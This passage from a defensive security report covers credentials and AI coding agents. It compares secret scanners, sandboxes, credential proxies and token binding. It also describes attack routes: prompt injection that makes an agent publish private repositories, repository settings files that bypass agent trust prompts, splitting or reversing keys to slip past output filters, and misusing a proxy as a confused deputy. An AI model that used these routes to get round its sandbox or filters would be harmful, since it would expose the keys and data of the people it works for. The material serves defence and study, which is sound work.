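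A defender can use the same two criteria. For each live credential, they run the effective-authority procedure as if someone held only that credential, which produces a list of what the holder could eventually read or change. The table shows a made-up company's four live credentials, ordered by how urgently the company should deal with them.

| Credential | What it leads to | Systems it can change directly | Systems it can change in the end |
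|---|---|---|---|
| Key for updating one cloud function | The function runs as an administrator of the whole cloud account | 1 | 40 |
| Key for reading build logs | An old log contains a deployment token | 0 | 12 |
| Payment key for refunds of up to £50 | Nothing further | 1 | 1 |
| Administrator password for a test wiki | Nothing further | 1 | 1 |

The log-reading key has the second-greatest reach of these credentials, but someone who judged them by their labels might start with the administrator password and leave that key until last.

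The urgency of a credential depends on the harm it allows as well as the number of systems it reaches. The refund key and the wiki password each reach one system, but the refund key comes first because its misuse can lose the company money. A credential that reaches a single database of medical records may rank above one that reaches 12 test servers. Read-only access also counts if the data are sensitive. If two credentials lead to the same harm, the one with the shorter route is more urgent, since the intruder could fail or be noticed at each extra step.

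The list must include systems outside the company. Tom's Hardware reports that the security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the address used in the ConnectWise attack in almost 1,000 customer environments, and that sign-ins succeeded in more than 300 of them. In one environment, an application had given itself the highest administrator role. An inventory of ConnectWise's own servers would not have included any of these environments.

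Looking up a credential's permissions in the issuing service's settings is better than trying the credential out, because a test may change something and shows only the permissions the tester thought to check. Some cloud platforms have tools that help with this, such as AWS's Access Analyzer, which reports who can reach which resources and which permissions nobody uses. The intruder Sysdig described read its findings, presumably to look for further routes, and a defender can read them before an attack.

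The most urgent credential isn't always the best place for a permanent fix. In the table, revoking the deployment token would reduce the log-reading key's reach from 12 systems to none, and do the same for anyone else who can read the logs. But the next build may print a new token, so someone also has to stop builds from printing tokens.

A live credential belongs near the top of the list if nobody can establish what it gives access to. An old key with no known owner may open only a forgotten wiki, but the users in Sysdig's and Microsoft's cases would probably not have looked dangerous either until someone traced what they could access.

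## How accurately scanning tools find secrets

A company can revoke or rank only the credentials it knows about. It usually finds them with a scanner, a program that searches text for secrets. Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. Low precision wastes staff time, but low recall matters more when deciding what an agent may read, because the agent can read every secret the scanner missed.

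### How a scanner works

Most scanners start with patterns. Many services issue keys in a fixed format, so a scanner can describe the format with a regular expression, a compact notation for text. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, give this one for the payment company Stripe:

```
(?i)(sk|pk)_(test|live)_[0-9a-z]{10,32}
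```

One pattern for Stripe keys matches "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits. It also matches obvious dummies, such as "sk_live_" followed by ten 1s. Patterns work well for the keys of known services, but they can't describe a password, which can be any string.

Many scanners therefore also measure entropy, which is high when a string contains many different characters in similar numbers. Shannon's formula gives it in bits per character:

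```
H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that consists of character i. In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the string and each of the six other letters makes up 1/8:

```
H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.75
```

The random string "k7Qz93hT" has an entropy of 3 bits per character, the maximum for eight characters, so entropy barely distinguishes it from "password". A scanner that reports only strings above 3.5 bits misses every eight-character password. Entropy works better for long random keys, but in an example from Basak and colleagues, "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores about 4.1, much the same as a random-looking string of 47 characters. Git commit identifiers also look random and cause many false alarms.

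Surrounding context can help scanners identify passwords and other strings that have no fixed format. A variable called db_password suggests a real secret, and a folder of examples suggests a dummy. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that applies more than 40 patterns, rejects candidates with low entropy, and assigns lower confidence to anything from test or example files. The last step removes many false alarms but can hide a real key that a developer used in a test.

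Some scanners then test whether the candidate secret works on the service. TruffleHog, the scanner that the Shai-Hulud 2 worm used, checks an Amazon key by querying Amazon for the account it belongs to. This method works for services that offer such a check. A successful check is good evidence that the key is live, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it is dead, because the service may be temporarily unreachable or accept the key only from certain addresses.

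Newer detectors give a possible secret and its surrounding text to a language model, which classifies it as real or harmless. This helps with ambiguous cases, such as a realistic key in a tutorial. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has models examine the string, then the text around it, and finally how the rest of the project uses it. A private key in its own file may look the same whether it is real or a sample, but a payment program that loads the key suggests it is real.

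### The 2023 comparison of nine tools

Basak and colleagues tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 candidate strings from 818 public GitHub repositories. Two researchers had checked the candidates by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets. Many were copies, leaving 4,457 different secrets.

| Tool | Precision | Recall, found anywhere in the repository | Recall, every copy in its exact place |
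|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 75% | 36% | 3% |
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 86% |
| Commercial X (vendor withheld its name) | 25% | 48% | 22% |
| ggshield, from GitGuardian | 19% | 46% | 23% |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 31% |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 4% |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | Not measurable |
| Whispers | Under 1% | 38% | 1% |
| SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% | Not measurable |

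One alert is enough to get a secret revoked, so the first recall column matters most to a company that revokes the secrets it finds. A company that only deletes secrets from files needs the second column, because an agent can read any copy that remains.

A tool's overall recall can hide large differences between types of secret. TruffleHog found 98 per cent of the database and server addresses that contained credentials, but only 17 per cent of the passwords. Gitleaks found 41 per cent of the addresses and 85 per cent of the passwords. Using both tools helps, because TruffleHog found 334 secrets that Gitleaks and SpectralOps both missed. Adding those to Gitleaks' results would raise its recall from 88 to about 95 per cent.

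Some of the misses had simple causes. GitGuardian's ggshield skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. TruffleHog had no rules for some services, and Whispers used rules last updated in August 2021.

The tools have changed since then, so the table is a poor guide to which one to buy now. GitGuardian, for example, has upgraded its false-alarm filter and says it accepts a small risk of removing ambiguous cases, including test credentials.

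### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests confirm that pattern-based scanners can produce many false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran TruffleHog on repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, and had security experts check 2,000 randomly chosen alerts. Fewer than 3.4 per cent were real secrets. The rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4 per cent of all alerts, many of them triggered by commit identifiers.

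The paper's own detector, Argus, achieved 96 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall on 97 cases, of which 57 were real secrets and 40 were harmless strings. These results imply that it wrongly flagged about two of the harmless strings, or 5 per cent. Its precision depends heavily on the share of candidates that are real. If only 34 of every 1,000 were real, as in the TruffleHog sample, Argus would report about 32 real secrets and 48 harmless strings, a precision of about 40 per cent. This is only a rough estimate because the test had so few cases.

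*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used a larger test set of 3,000 SecretBench candidates, half of them real secrets. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each candidate from about 200 characters of surrounding text. The model raised 4 false alarms and missed 37 secrets. At the same error rates, its precision would still be about 93 per cent if only 34 in 1,000 candidates were real.

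Without the training, the same model did little better than guessing. GPT-4o, a larger model, reached 93 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall when the prompt included a few examples. Newer models may do better, but a company can run a small trained model on its own computers. Rahman and colleagues' model took about 0.2 seconds per candidate on a single graphics card.

Language models do worse when they have to find the problems themselves. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models as general security scanners. The models often reported code that loads secrets from a separate .env file as if the code itself contained them. They took about 30 to 90 seconds per file, too slow to run whenever a developer saves a change.

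Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, showed that a tiny change in the text around a key can make a scanner miss it. Mishra generated keys from the scanners' own patterns and placed them in different contexts, such as a quoted setting or a YAML file. A scanner that recognises a key in one context should recognise it in the others.

Mishra's own scanner found at least 99.76 per cent of the keys in ten contexts, but only 52 per cent when the key ended in a hyphen. Regular expressions often mark the end of a key with a "word boundary", a point between a letter or digit and some other character. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so two rules missed the key completely and three matched a shortened version. A shortened key would fail when tested against the service, so a scanner could report a working key as inactive.

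Gitleaks had a different fault. It recognised a key only if the next character was on a fixed list, which affected six of the nine key types it detected in the test. TruffleHog had neither fault but covered the fewest key types. Mishra found no statistically significant difference in recall between the three scanners, partly because the comparison covered only ten key types. How often the hyphen fault matters depends on the key format. One common format can't end in a hyphen, while another ends in one about once in 64 keys.

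### Who builds and labels the tests

SecretBench drew its candidates from the output of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so it leaves out any secret that both tools missed. This probably makes every tool's recall look too high, and it may favour those two in particular. *AssetHarvester* (2024) traced how values move through a program and found 86 secrets that were not in SecretBench.

The language-model studies also don't measure how many secrets the patterns missed, because Argus's test cases came from a TruffleHog scan and Rahman and colleagues' came from SecretBench. SecretBench contains many copies of the same secrets. If copies of one secret were in both the training and test data, Rahman and colleagues' model may have memorized some answers.

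Developers often build the tests for their own tools. Zhang and colleagues' scanner found 40 of 42 security problems in a test they created, and it raised six false alarms. Only some of the 42 problems were exposed credentials. One of the two problems the scanner missed was a credential in a Markdown file, a format coding agents commonly use for instructions.

People also disagree about what counts as a secret. SecretBench labels some Stripe test keys as secrets even though Stripe's documentation allows them in public web pages, so Rahman and colleagues' model was marked wrong for calling them harmless. Rahman and colleagues praise the model for ignoring a login function with the user name "user123" and the password "password", because real credentials are usually more complex. But an agent can use that login if it works. Wang and colleagues exclude secrets that a developer published on purpose,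 which makes sense in a study of leaks, but a reviewer should still include any that permit changes.

### A store with 1,000 secrets

Suppose a company's files contain 1,000 different secrets, each in one place, and 120 of them are live, the same 12 per cent share that GitGuardian found on open GitLab servers. The company runs one scanner, and staff revoke every real secret it reports. The first three rows of the table use the 2023 precision and recall figures, and the last adds Rahman and colleagues' trained model as a filter on Gitleaks' alerts.

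| Scanner | Alerts | False alarms | Secrets found | Secrets missed | Live secrets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 1,913 | 1,033 | 880 | 120 | 14 |
| TruffleHog | 8,667 | 8,147 | 520 | 480 | 58 |
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 480 | 120 | 360 | 640 | 77 |
| Gitleaks, then the trained model | 861 | 3 | 858 | 142 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that a missed secret is as likely to be live as any other and that the model would perform as well on Gitleaks' alerts as it did in its own test. It also simplifies the 2023 results, which give precision over all alerts but this kind of recall over different secrets.

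GitHub's scanner has the highest precision of the three but misses the most live secrets. The language model removes almost all of Gitleaks' false alarms, but about three more live secrets go undetected. That may be a good trade, because someone has to check the alerts. At two minutes each, checking Gitleaks' false alarms alone would take about 34 hours, and TruffleHog's about 270. Basak and colleagues cite a survey at one company in which developers bypassed scanner alerts because so many were false, and any real secret behind an ignored alert stays exposed.

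A much better scanner might still leave a usable key. If a scanner misses 1 per cent of secrets at random, the chance that it misses at least one of the 120 live ones is:

```
1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%
```

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all 120 secrets, the scanner could miss only about one in 2,300. Even in a small project with five live secrets, a scanner with Gitleaks' recall of 88 per cent has a 47 per cent chance of missing at least one.

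A scanner without a rule for a certain type of key tends to miss every key of that type, so real misses are not random. This can benefit a company that doesn't use that type, but scanning again with the same tool won't help a company that does. A reviewer can test for such gaps by placing dummy secrets in the formats the company uses where the agent can read them, then counting how many the scanner reports. The dummies should look random, since a scanner may rightly ignore "test123".

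### What scanners miss

Scanning tools often miss secrets inside saved commands. Apiiro studied the commands that Claude Code saves and found that Gitleaks and TruffleHog mostly missed passwords typed after PGPASSWORD=, sshpass -p or mysql -p, according to Cybernews. The tools can miss a password such as "rainy-harbour" because it has no provider's prefix and its entropy is only about 3.2 bits per character. TechTalks quotes a similar explanation from Lakera for why GitHub's security tools often miss keys in the files where Claude Code saves commands. Gitleaks and TruffleHog both accept custom rules, so a company can add one for each of these commands.

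A password in a sentence is harder for a scanner to find, because no fixed text needs to come before it. A ticket may say "log in as Maria, it's her dog's name and 2019". A person or an agent might work out the password from other messages, but a scanner that searches for strings has nothing to report, because the ticket doesn't contain the password itself.

Developers may also split a secret between two variables or encode it in Base64. A capable agent can still reconstruct the secret in either case. Some scanners decode common formats, but Wang and colleagues note that TruffleHog has trouble with complex encodings.

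A scanner can also miss a secret because it never reads the material that contains it. A scan of the current files misses secrets in older commits. In a Docker image, a file deleted in a later layer can remain in an earlier one, so the scanner has to check every layer. In the 2023 comparison, only Commercial X could read text in screenshots and scanned PDFs. Many language models can also read such text.

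Keys can also end up in agent instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which coding agents read at the start of a session. In more than eight out of ten cases that Radware examined, a person had typed the key into the file. Radware's *The New .env* says most teams' scanners don't yet watch these files. Radware sells security products, though, and a scanner that covers every text file should open them. A reviewer can check by putting a dummy key in one and running the scanner.

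Some secrets, such as a token that a script fetches from a vault and prints, aren't in any file when the scan runs. Chen and colleagues say that existing detectors don't cover secrets printed into the agent's context, passed through environment variables or written into an agent skill's plain-language instructions.

### The limits of checking whether a secret works

Scanners can greatly reduce false alarms by testing each possible secret against the service it would unlock. When Basak and colleagues told TruffleHog to report only secrets it had verified, its precision rose from 6 to 90 per cent, and its alerts fell from almost 100,000 to 611. Some of the secrets it left out may no longer have worked, but others were of types it couldn't test. Some of the 611 were dummies, such as a web address with the password "password".

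GitGuardian claims that companies that rank secrets only by whether they still work ignore 46 per cent of the critical ones. Many of these are private keys, passwords and custom tokens that cannot be tested automatically. It adds that about 10 per cent of working secrets have little impact, for instance because they open only a test system.

Of the 1.3 million secrets GitGuardian says nobody can currently validate, it rates only 17,000, or about 1.3 per cent, as critical. A company that gave all of them top priority would spend most of its time on less serious ones. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in this claim, because its software ranks secrets by risk. Its own risk score decides which secrets count as critical, and the data come from its business customers, so an independent assessment could give a very different percentage.

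The basic argument still holds, because the lack of a test doesn't show that a secret has stopped working. A reviewer can often find out another way, such as by asking the owner or checking when the secret was last used. GitGuardian and Google, for example, compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates. They matched 4.5 per cent of the keys, and about 2,600 of the matching certificates were still valid in September 2025.

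### Where to place scans

The same scanner can prevent different things depending on when it runs.

| Where the scan runs | What it can still prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's computer, before a commit | The secret entering the repository's history | A local agent reading the original file |
| On the server, at push | Colleagues and their agents getting the secret from the shared repository | A local agent reading the file or the local history |
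| Across the full history | Future use, if the owner revokes the secret | Reading that has already happened |
| On what an agent reads | The secret entering the context, the model provider's systems and the transcript | Another program reading the same file |
| On what an agent writes | The secret reaching people who see the answer | The agent using the secret itself |

A scan before each commit catches a mistake when it is easiest to fix, because the developer can remove the secret before anyone else has a copy. But the scan has to be fast, and developers may skip it. A scan at push doesn't depend on each developer's setup. GitGuardian credits GitHub's push scan, Push Protection, with stopping some of the most common credentials, but says it misses new providers' keys until GitHub adds rules for them. In 2025, GitGuardian found 113,000 keys for the AI company DeepSeek in public commits.

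Neither scan covers secrets that people committed earlier. Before a company connects an agent to a repository, it should therefore scan the repository's full history and the tickets, documents and mail the agent will read.

A filter on what an agent reads can catch a secret just before it enters the context. It can also catch secrets that a script prints while the agent runs, if every tool's output passes through it. Sonar's *your secrets are leaking to ai coding agents* recommends a separate scanner for this, so that detection doesn't depend on the model that is about to receive the secret. Sonar sells code-checking tools, but its reasoning is correct and also applies to filtering security emails.

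A false alarm in a filter, unlike one in a report, can remove information the agent needs. If the filter replaces a commit identifier with asterisks, the agent may be unable to find the change that caused a bug. If the company loosens the filter to avoid this, more secrets get through. Real keys can be hard to distinguish from other strings in conversations with AI models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used patterns and a trained classifier to search users' prompts for keys, then inspected 209 conversations by hand and found real keys in 111.

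A filter on the agent's output can keep the people who read its answers from seeing a key, and it can stop some leaks to outsiders. It is easier to get past than a filter on input, because an attacker can tell the agent to spell the key backwards or send it in pieces. The output filter must also cover everything the agent can send besides its final answer.

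## Keeping credentials from an agent and limiting what a copy can do

A filter can protect only the secrets it recognises. A company can avoid this problem by keeping credentials where the agent can't read them, and it can also make any leaked copies less useful. Defences that keep credentials from the agent differ mainly in what enforces them, which may be the model itself, the program around it, the operating system, or a separate program outside the agent's reach.

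### Instructions to the model

The weakest defence is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Never open .env files" or "Never reveal this token", which only the model's behaviour enforces. Such an instruction is easy to add and may prevent some accidents. But an agent that obeys the first example might still search the project for "DATABASE_URL" and get the line with the password in the results. The second doesn't keep the token from the agent, because the token is already in its context. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* points out that a model follows instructions only with some probability and that a well-crafted prompt injection can get around them.

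Auth0, which sells login software, gives the example of an assistant that sends phone notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer puts the key in the prompt and has the model pass it to the tool as an input. The key stays in the context for the whole session. In the corrected version, the model supplies only the recipient and the message, and the tool's code fetches the key and sends the notification.

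Auth0 adds that the key can safely be on the agent's machine as long as it stays out of the agent's context. This is true if the agent's only tool sends notifications. If the agent also has a file reader or a command line under the same account, it may be able to read the environment variable containing the key.

Users can also put a key into the context by typing it into the chat. In OpenClaw, the agent can instead name the credential it needs, and the user types the value into a masked prompt. The value goes straight into a store, without entering the chat, the transcript or the context.

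### Ignore files and deny rules

An ignore file lists files that a coding agent should leave alone, and a deny rule makes the agent's program refuse certain tool calls. The program enforces both, so they work even if the model requests a protected file. But each covers only some of the ways a file's contents can reach the model.

An ignore file doesn't affect what a developer's own code adds to the prompt. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the coding agent Cursor's ignore file as opt-in and inconsistent.

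Claude Code has two easily confused settings that can block access to a file. A permission rule can stop its file reader from opening the file, and also applies to shell commands run in its sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Anthropic warns that a sandbox setting called denyRead blocks only those shell commands, not the file reader. A reviewer who finds a file's name in the settings therefore needs to check which setting lists it.

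A rule for one path also leaves other copies readable, and the Shai-Hulud 2 uploads suggest that there are often several.

Files in a repository may turn the rules off. Ganesan lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 in which a repository's settings files bypassed the agent's trust prompts. He attributes them to safeguards that ran inside the agent they were supposed to constrain. Claude Code now ignores some settings if they come from a repository, including one that would turn off the sandbox's file restrictions.

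### Accounts and containers without the secrets

The operating system can limit which files an agent can read without relying on the agent's own program. The simplest way is to run the agent under its own user account, which has no permission to open the developer's home folder. A container or virtual machine goes further by giving the agent its own file system, and no prompt can make the agent read secrets that aren't there.

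Default settings may not keep credentials from an agent. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic explains that after a user turns it on, commands can still read the entire computer, including credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each one, such as the SSH folder and the variable GITHUB_TOKEN. It also covers only shell commands, so the file reader and local MCP servers run outside it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide from an open-source project, gives the same warning about the tools for reading and editing files. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run the whole Claude Code program in a container or virtual machine.

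Commands can also run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs them without the sandbox unless a setting makes it stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The retry normally requires approval, but a rule that allows the command also approves the retry. A developer who once answered "Yes, and don't ask again" may therefore have approved running that command with full access to the computer. An administrator can turn off these retries.

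The container software company Docker runs coding agents in small virtual machines that contain the project folder but nothing from the home folder. Docker argues that the Nx malware, which made installed agents search for credential files, would have found nothing there. That is plausible for keys in the home folder, but an .env file in the project folder would still be in the virtual machine.

The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex removes secrets before the agent starts, instead of keeping them in a separate place. A setup script receives them first, for instance to install private software. The agent then works offline by default. It could still read a secret if the setup script had saved one to a file.

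The agent can't run code that needs the secrets removed this way. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer describes a Python program that calls several language models each time it runs, so it needs their keys for as long as the container exists.

Secrets can also reach a container from outside its own files through environment variables, which a command normally inherits from the program that started it. Vaughan notes that the command-line version of Codex filters these variables before it starts a command. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code the agent writes can read secrets in environment variables, so a secrets manager doesn't help if it supplies them that way.

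On a cloud server, a program can often get the machine's identity credential by requesting it from a fixed local address, usually 169.254.169.254. An agent in a container with no stored credentials may be able to do the same, so a reviewer should check that the agent can't reach this address.

### A request through a credential proxy

An agent that only needs to read files can work in a container without secrets, but many agents have to log in to something. A credential proxy is a program outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to approved requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Docker's *Manage credentials* and LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* described such designs in 2026. LangChain's is for agents that developers build themselves.

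The invoice request from the beginning of the report shows how it works. Suppose an agent in a sandbox has to fetch invoice 1042 from the billing service:

1. **Placeholder.** Before the session, the owner saves the real key outside the sandbox, for instance in the operating system's keychain, and names billing.example as the only host that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the variable BILLING_KEY contains a meaningless placeholder. Claude Code creates a new placeholder for each session.
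2. **Request.** The agent runs a command that uses the placeholder as if it were the key. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes to the proxy.
3. **Destination check.** The proxy checks whether the sandbox may contact this host, and whether the host may receive this key. If the agent tries to send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the proxy refuses the connection. If the host is permitted but may not receive this key, it gets only the placeholder.
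4. **Insertion.** TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, would normally hide the request from the proxy. The owner therefore sets up the sandbox to trust the proxy's own certificate, which lets the proxy decrypt the request and replace the placeholder. It then sends the request to the billing service over a second encrypted connection.
5. **Reply.** The proxy passes the service's reply back to the sandbox. Some proxies first replace certain secrets in it. If a service returns a new login token, for example, Docker's proxy normally keeps the real token outside the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder.

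The request changes in only one line:

```
From the sandbox to the proxy:
GET /invoices/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-4821

From the proxy to the billing service:
GET /invoices/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example
Authorization: Bearer k7Qz93hTmW
```

The billing service's reply contains the invoice but not the key, so the key doesn't appear in the context, the transcript or the answer. If the owner forgets to let Claude Code's proxy decrypt the traffic, the billing service receives the placeholder and rejects the request, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose the key.

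A design by the engineer joe-b-security (2026) checks a secret's destination in three layers. The agent's program rejects tool calls to the wrong host, the operating system lets the sandbox contact only the proxy, and the proxy connects only to the host recorded for that secret. The real key could reach another host only if all three layers failed at once.

### How a secret can still get past the proxy

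Replies are harder to control than requests. A service may have a debugging page that returns everything it received, including the key. Anthropic notes that letting Claude Code's proxy decrypt traffic doesn't make it filter the content, so such a reply could put the real key into the agent's context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that even when a request is valid, a trusted component must check the response for secrets the agent isn't allowed to see. Like any scanner, such a component would miss some secrets.

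A proxy can also reveal the key if it replaces the placeholder in the wrong part of a request. Docker has an experimental option, meant for services that expect the key somewhere unusual, that replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to the chosen hosts. If one of those hosts publishes comments, an agent could post a comment containing the placeholder, and the proxy would insert the real key into the published text. Docker's standard method avoids this by writing the key only into the authentication header, the part of the request that normally carries it.

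The list of permitted hosts needs similar care. If a Claude Code user hides a key but doesn't specify which hosts may receive it, the proxy inserts the key into requests to every host the sandbox may contact, and whoever runs those hosts could see it.

Default settings can also leave a secret exposed. Claude Code can hide just the secret part of a configuration file if the user supplies a pattern that identifies it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the file unprotected by default, so a mistake in the pattern exposes the whole file on Linux. Docker warns that if a third-party agent logs in inside the sandbox, the login stores the real token there.

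The proxy becomes a valuable target because it holds the real keys. Infisical, which makes a proxy that runs on the user's own computer, says a sandbox has to keep the agent away from the proxy. On Linux machines without a keychain, Docker's tool saves secrets in an ordinary file that only file permissions protect. OpenClaw warns that a plaintext copy of a key left elsewhere on the disk remains readable, so a company that sets up a proxy still has to find and delete the old copies.

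Some programs don't work with a proxy of this kind. Most database drivers make their own connections instead of using Claude Code's proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox. The user can run such a program outside the sandbox, but the program then has the user's full access, and Claude may be able to edit the script that starts it.

### Testing a proxy

Little published research measures how well these designs work. In Docker's demonstration, a command inside the sandbox prints the variable for an OpenAI key and gets only "proxy-managed". This confirms that one variable contained a placeholder in one setup. Anthropic's best-known result, which Inventive HQ repeats, is that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's own use. That figure measures convenience, so it doesn't show how many leaks the sandbox prevented.

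A reviewer can run a more useful test with a dummy key and two servers that the company controls:

1. Permit only the first server to receive the key, but let the sandbox contact both.
2. Ask the agent to print its environment variables and open the files where the real key might be. Only the placeholder should appear.
3. Have the agent send a request to each server. The first should receive the dummy key, and the second only the placeholder.
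4. Have the first server return the dummy key in its reply, and check whether it reaches the transcript.

The agent must run these commands itself. In Claude Code, commands that the user types directly usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it.

### Short life and narrow scope

If a copy gets out anyway, a short life limits how long it works. Suppose someone copies a token at a random moment in its life and needs eight minutes to use it, the average time from infection to login in Elastic's infostealer cases. The chance that a token with a life of T minutes still works by then is:

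```
(T − 8) / T
```

This is about 87 per cent for a one-hour token and 20 per cent for a ten-minute token. One-hour tokens therefore give little protection against a fast attacker, but any left in last month's transcripts will have expired. Ten-minute tokens need more renewals, about 48 in an eight-hour day instead of eight. The refresh token or other credential used for renewal must also stay outside the agent's reach. Build pipelines can avoid storing such a credential by using identity federation.

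Narrowing a credential's scope limits what anyone holding it can do. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could open. With a token for only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones, even if it still followed the attacker's instructions.

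The program that connects a customer's sandbox to OpenAI needs a key, and code that the agent writes can read it. OpenAI therefore provides a key that can only connect sandboxes, and tells customers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. Someone who copied the connection key might still cause trouble by connecting their own sandbox, but couldn't use the key for anything else.

### Binding a token to a key or device

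One way to create key-bound tokens is DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", which the internet standard RFC 9449 defines:

1. The program creates a key pair and includes the public key when it requests a token. The login server records a fingerprint of this key in the token.
2. For each request, the program signs a short proof with the private key. The proof contains the type of request, its address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
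3. The service checks the signature, compares the key with the fingerprint in the token, and rejects old proofs. It can also reject any proof it has seen before.

Someone who copies only the token can't sign a proof, and a copied proof works only briefly, for the same type of request to the same address. But a program that can use the private key during a session could sign proofs with later dates and save them. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service recently supplied.

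Mutual TLS binds a token to a program when the connection begins. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but with mutual TLS the program does too. Under RFC 8705, the token contains a fingerprint of the program's certificate, and the service rejects the token on a connection with any other certificate. This suits companies that already issue certificates to their servers. It complicates using a credential proxy, because the service sees the proxy's connection, so the proxy must hold the certificate's private key.

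Device-bound browser sessions apply the same idea to cookies. After login, the browser creates a key pair, preferably in the computer's security chip, and the website issues a cookie that soon expires. To renew it, the browser signs a challenge with the private key. A copied cookie stops working within minutes unless the thief can also use the key.

All three methods fail if an attacker can also copy the private key, as in the OpenClaw infection. Keeping the key in hardware prevents copying, but an attacker with access to the machine can still use it. Similarly, Docker's sandboxes let an agent request signatures from an SSH key on the host without being able to read the key. During the session, the agent can still log in wherever the key works and the network rules allow.

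Services also have to support key-bound tokens, and many don't. Ganesan notes that OAuth and MCP still issue bearer tokens by default.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

In November 2026, Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, which combines several of these limits in one design. It adapts passkeys for agents, since an ordinary passkey requires a person's gesture for every login. The authenticator is a separate program that holds private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. Suppose a developer wants an agent to update a software package:

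1. The authenticator creates a key for the package registry. The developer reads a plain-language draft of a mandate, which lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The developer signs it with their own passkey.
2. When the agent asks to do something, the program around the model takes the service's address from the live connection. An injected instruction therefore can't make the authenticator sign for one service while the agent is talking to another.
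3. The authenticator checks the mandate. It signs routine actions immediately. For publishing, it sends a summary to the developer's phone, and the approval covers only that one action.
4. The registry checks the signature, the mandate and the approval. It then issues a short-lived token and uses DPoP to bind it to the agent's key.

An agent can give another agent only a narrower mandate than its own. The authenticator also signs a record of every action it permits or refuses, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

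Ganesan has not built a full implementation and therefore reports no measurements of speed, usability or security. Ganesan, the designer, judges from informal analysis rather than testing that the design would have blocked three of five known attacks, including the Shai-Hulud worm, and contained the other two.

The design also has a weak point on ordinary computers, because most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. The authenticator has to rely on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights could defeat. Wider use would require many services to accept the new signatures. If a service doesn't accept them, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, much as existing proxies do.

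### Comparing the defences

The table shows how far each defence prevents four harms. It assumes correct settings and considers each defence by itself.

| Defence | The value enters the context | Someone copies it and uses it elsewhere | The agent misuses it during the session | It remains usable later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Sometimes prevents this | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
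| Ignore file or deny rule | For listed files and some tools | For listed files and some tools | For listed files and some tools | No |
| Account or container without the secret | Yes, unless a copy is inside | Yes, unless a copy is inside | Yes, as there is nothing to use | Yes, unless a copy is inside |
| Credential proxy | Yes, unless a reply contains it | Yes, unless a reply contains it | No | Yes, once the owner disconnects the agent |
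| Short life | No | Only after it expires | No | Yes |
| Narrow scope | No | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm |
| Binding to a key or device | No | Yes, if nobody can copy the key | No | Yes, once the agent can't use the key |
| Per-action rules in a proxy | No | No | Yes, for actions the rules refuse | No |
| Human approval of each action | No | Only if the service requires approval | Only if the person notices | Only if the service requires approval |
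| Agent Authenticator (not fully built) | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Partly, through mandates and approvals | Yes, after the mandate expires |

Only removing the credential altogether reliably prevents misuse during the session, and the agent then can't do work that requires it.

### Misuse through the proxy

If the agent changes GET to DELETE in the invoice request, the host is still billing.example and the placeholder is still valid, so the proxy inserts the real key. If the key's scope allows it, the billing service deletes the invoice, even though the agent never saw the key. The proxy is then a confused deputy, because it uses its authority to carry out a request that an attacker's text may have caused.

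Reviewers working out an agent's effective authority should therefore count everything the proxy will authenticate as one of the agent's permissions, and check what further access those permissions give. In the online shop's case, a proxy could have kept the cloud key itself from the contractor. But an agent able to send requests through the proxy could still have requested the deployment token from the vault, and the reply would have contained it in plain text unless the proxy filtered it out.

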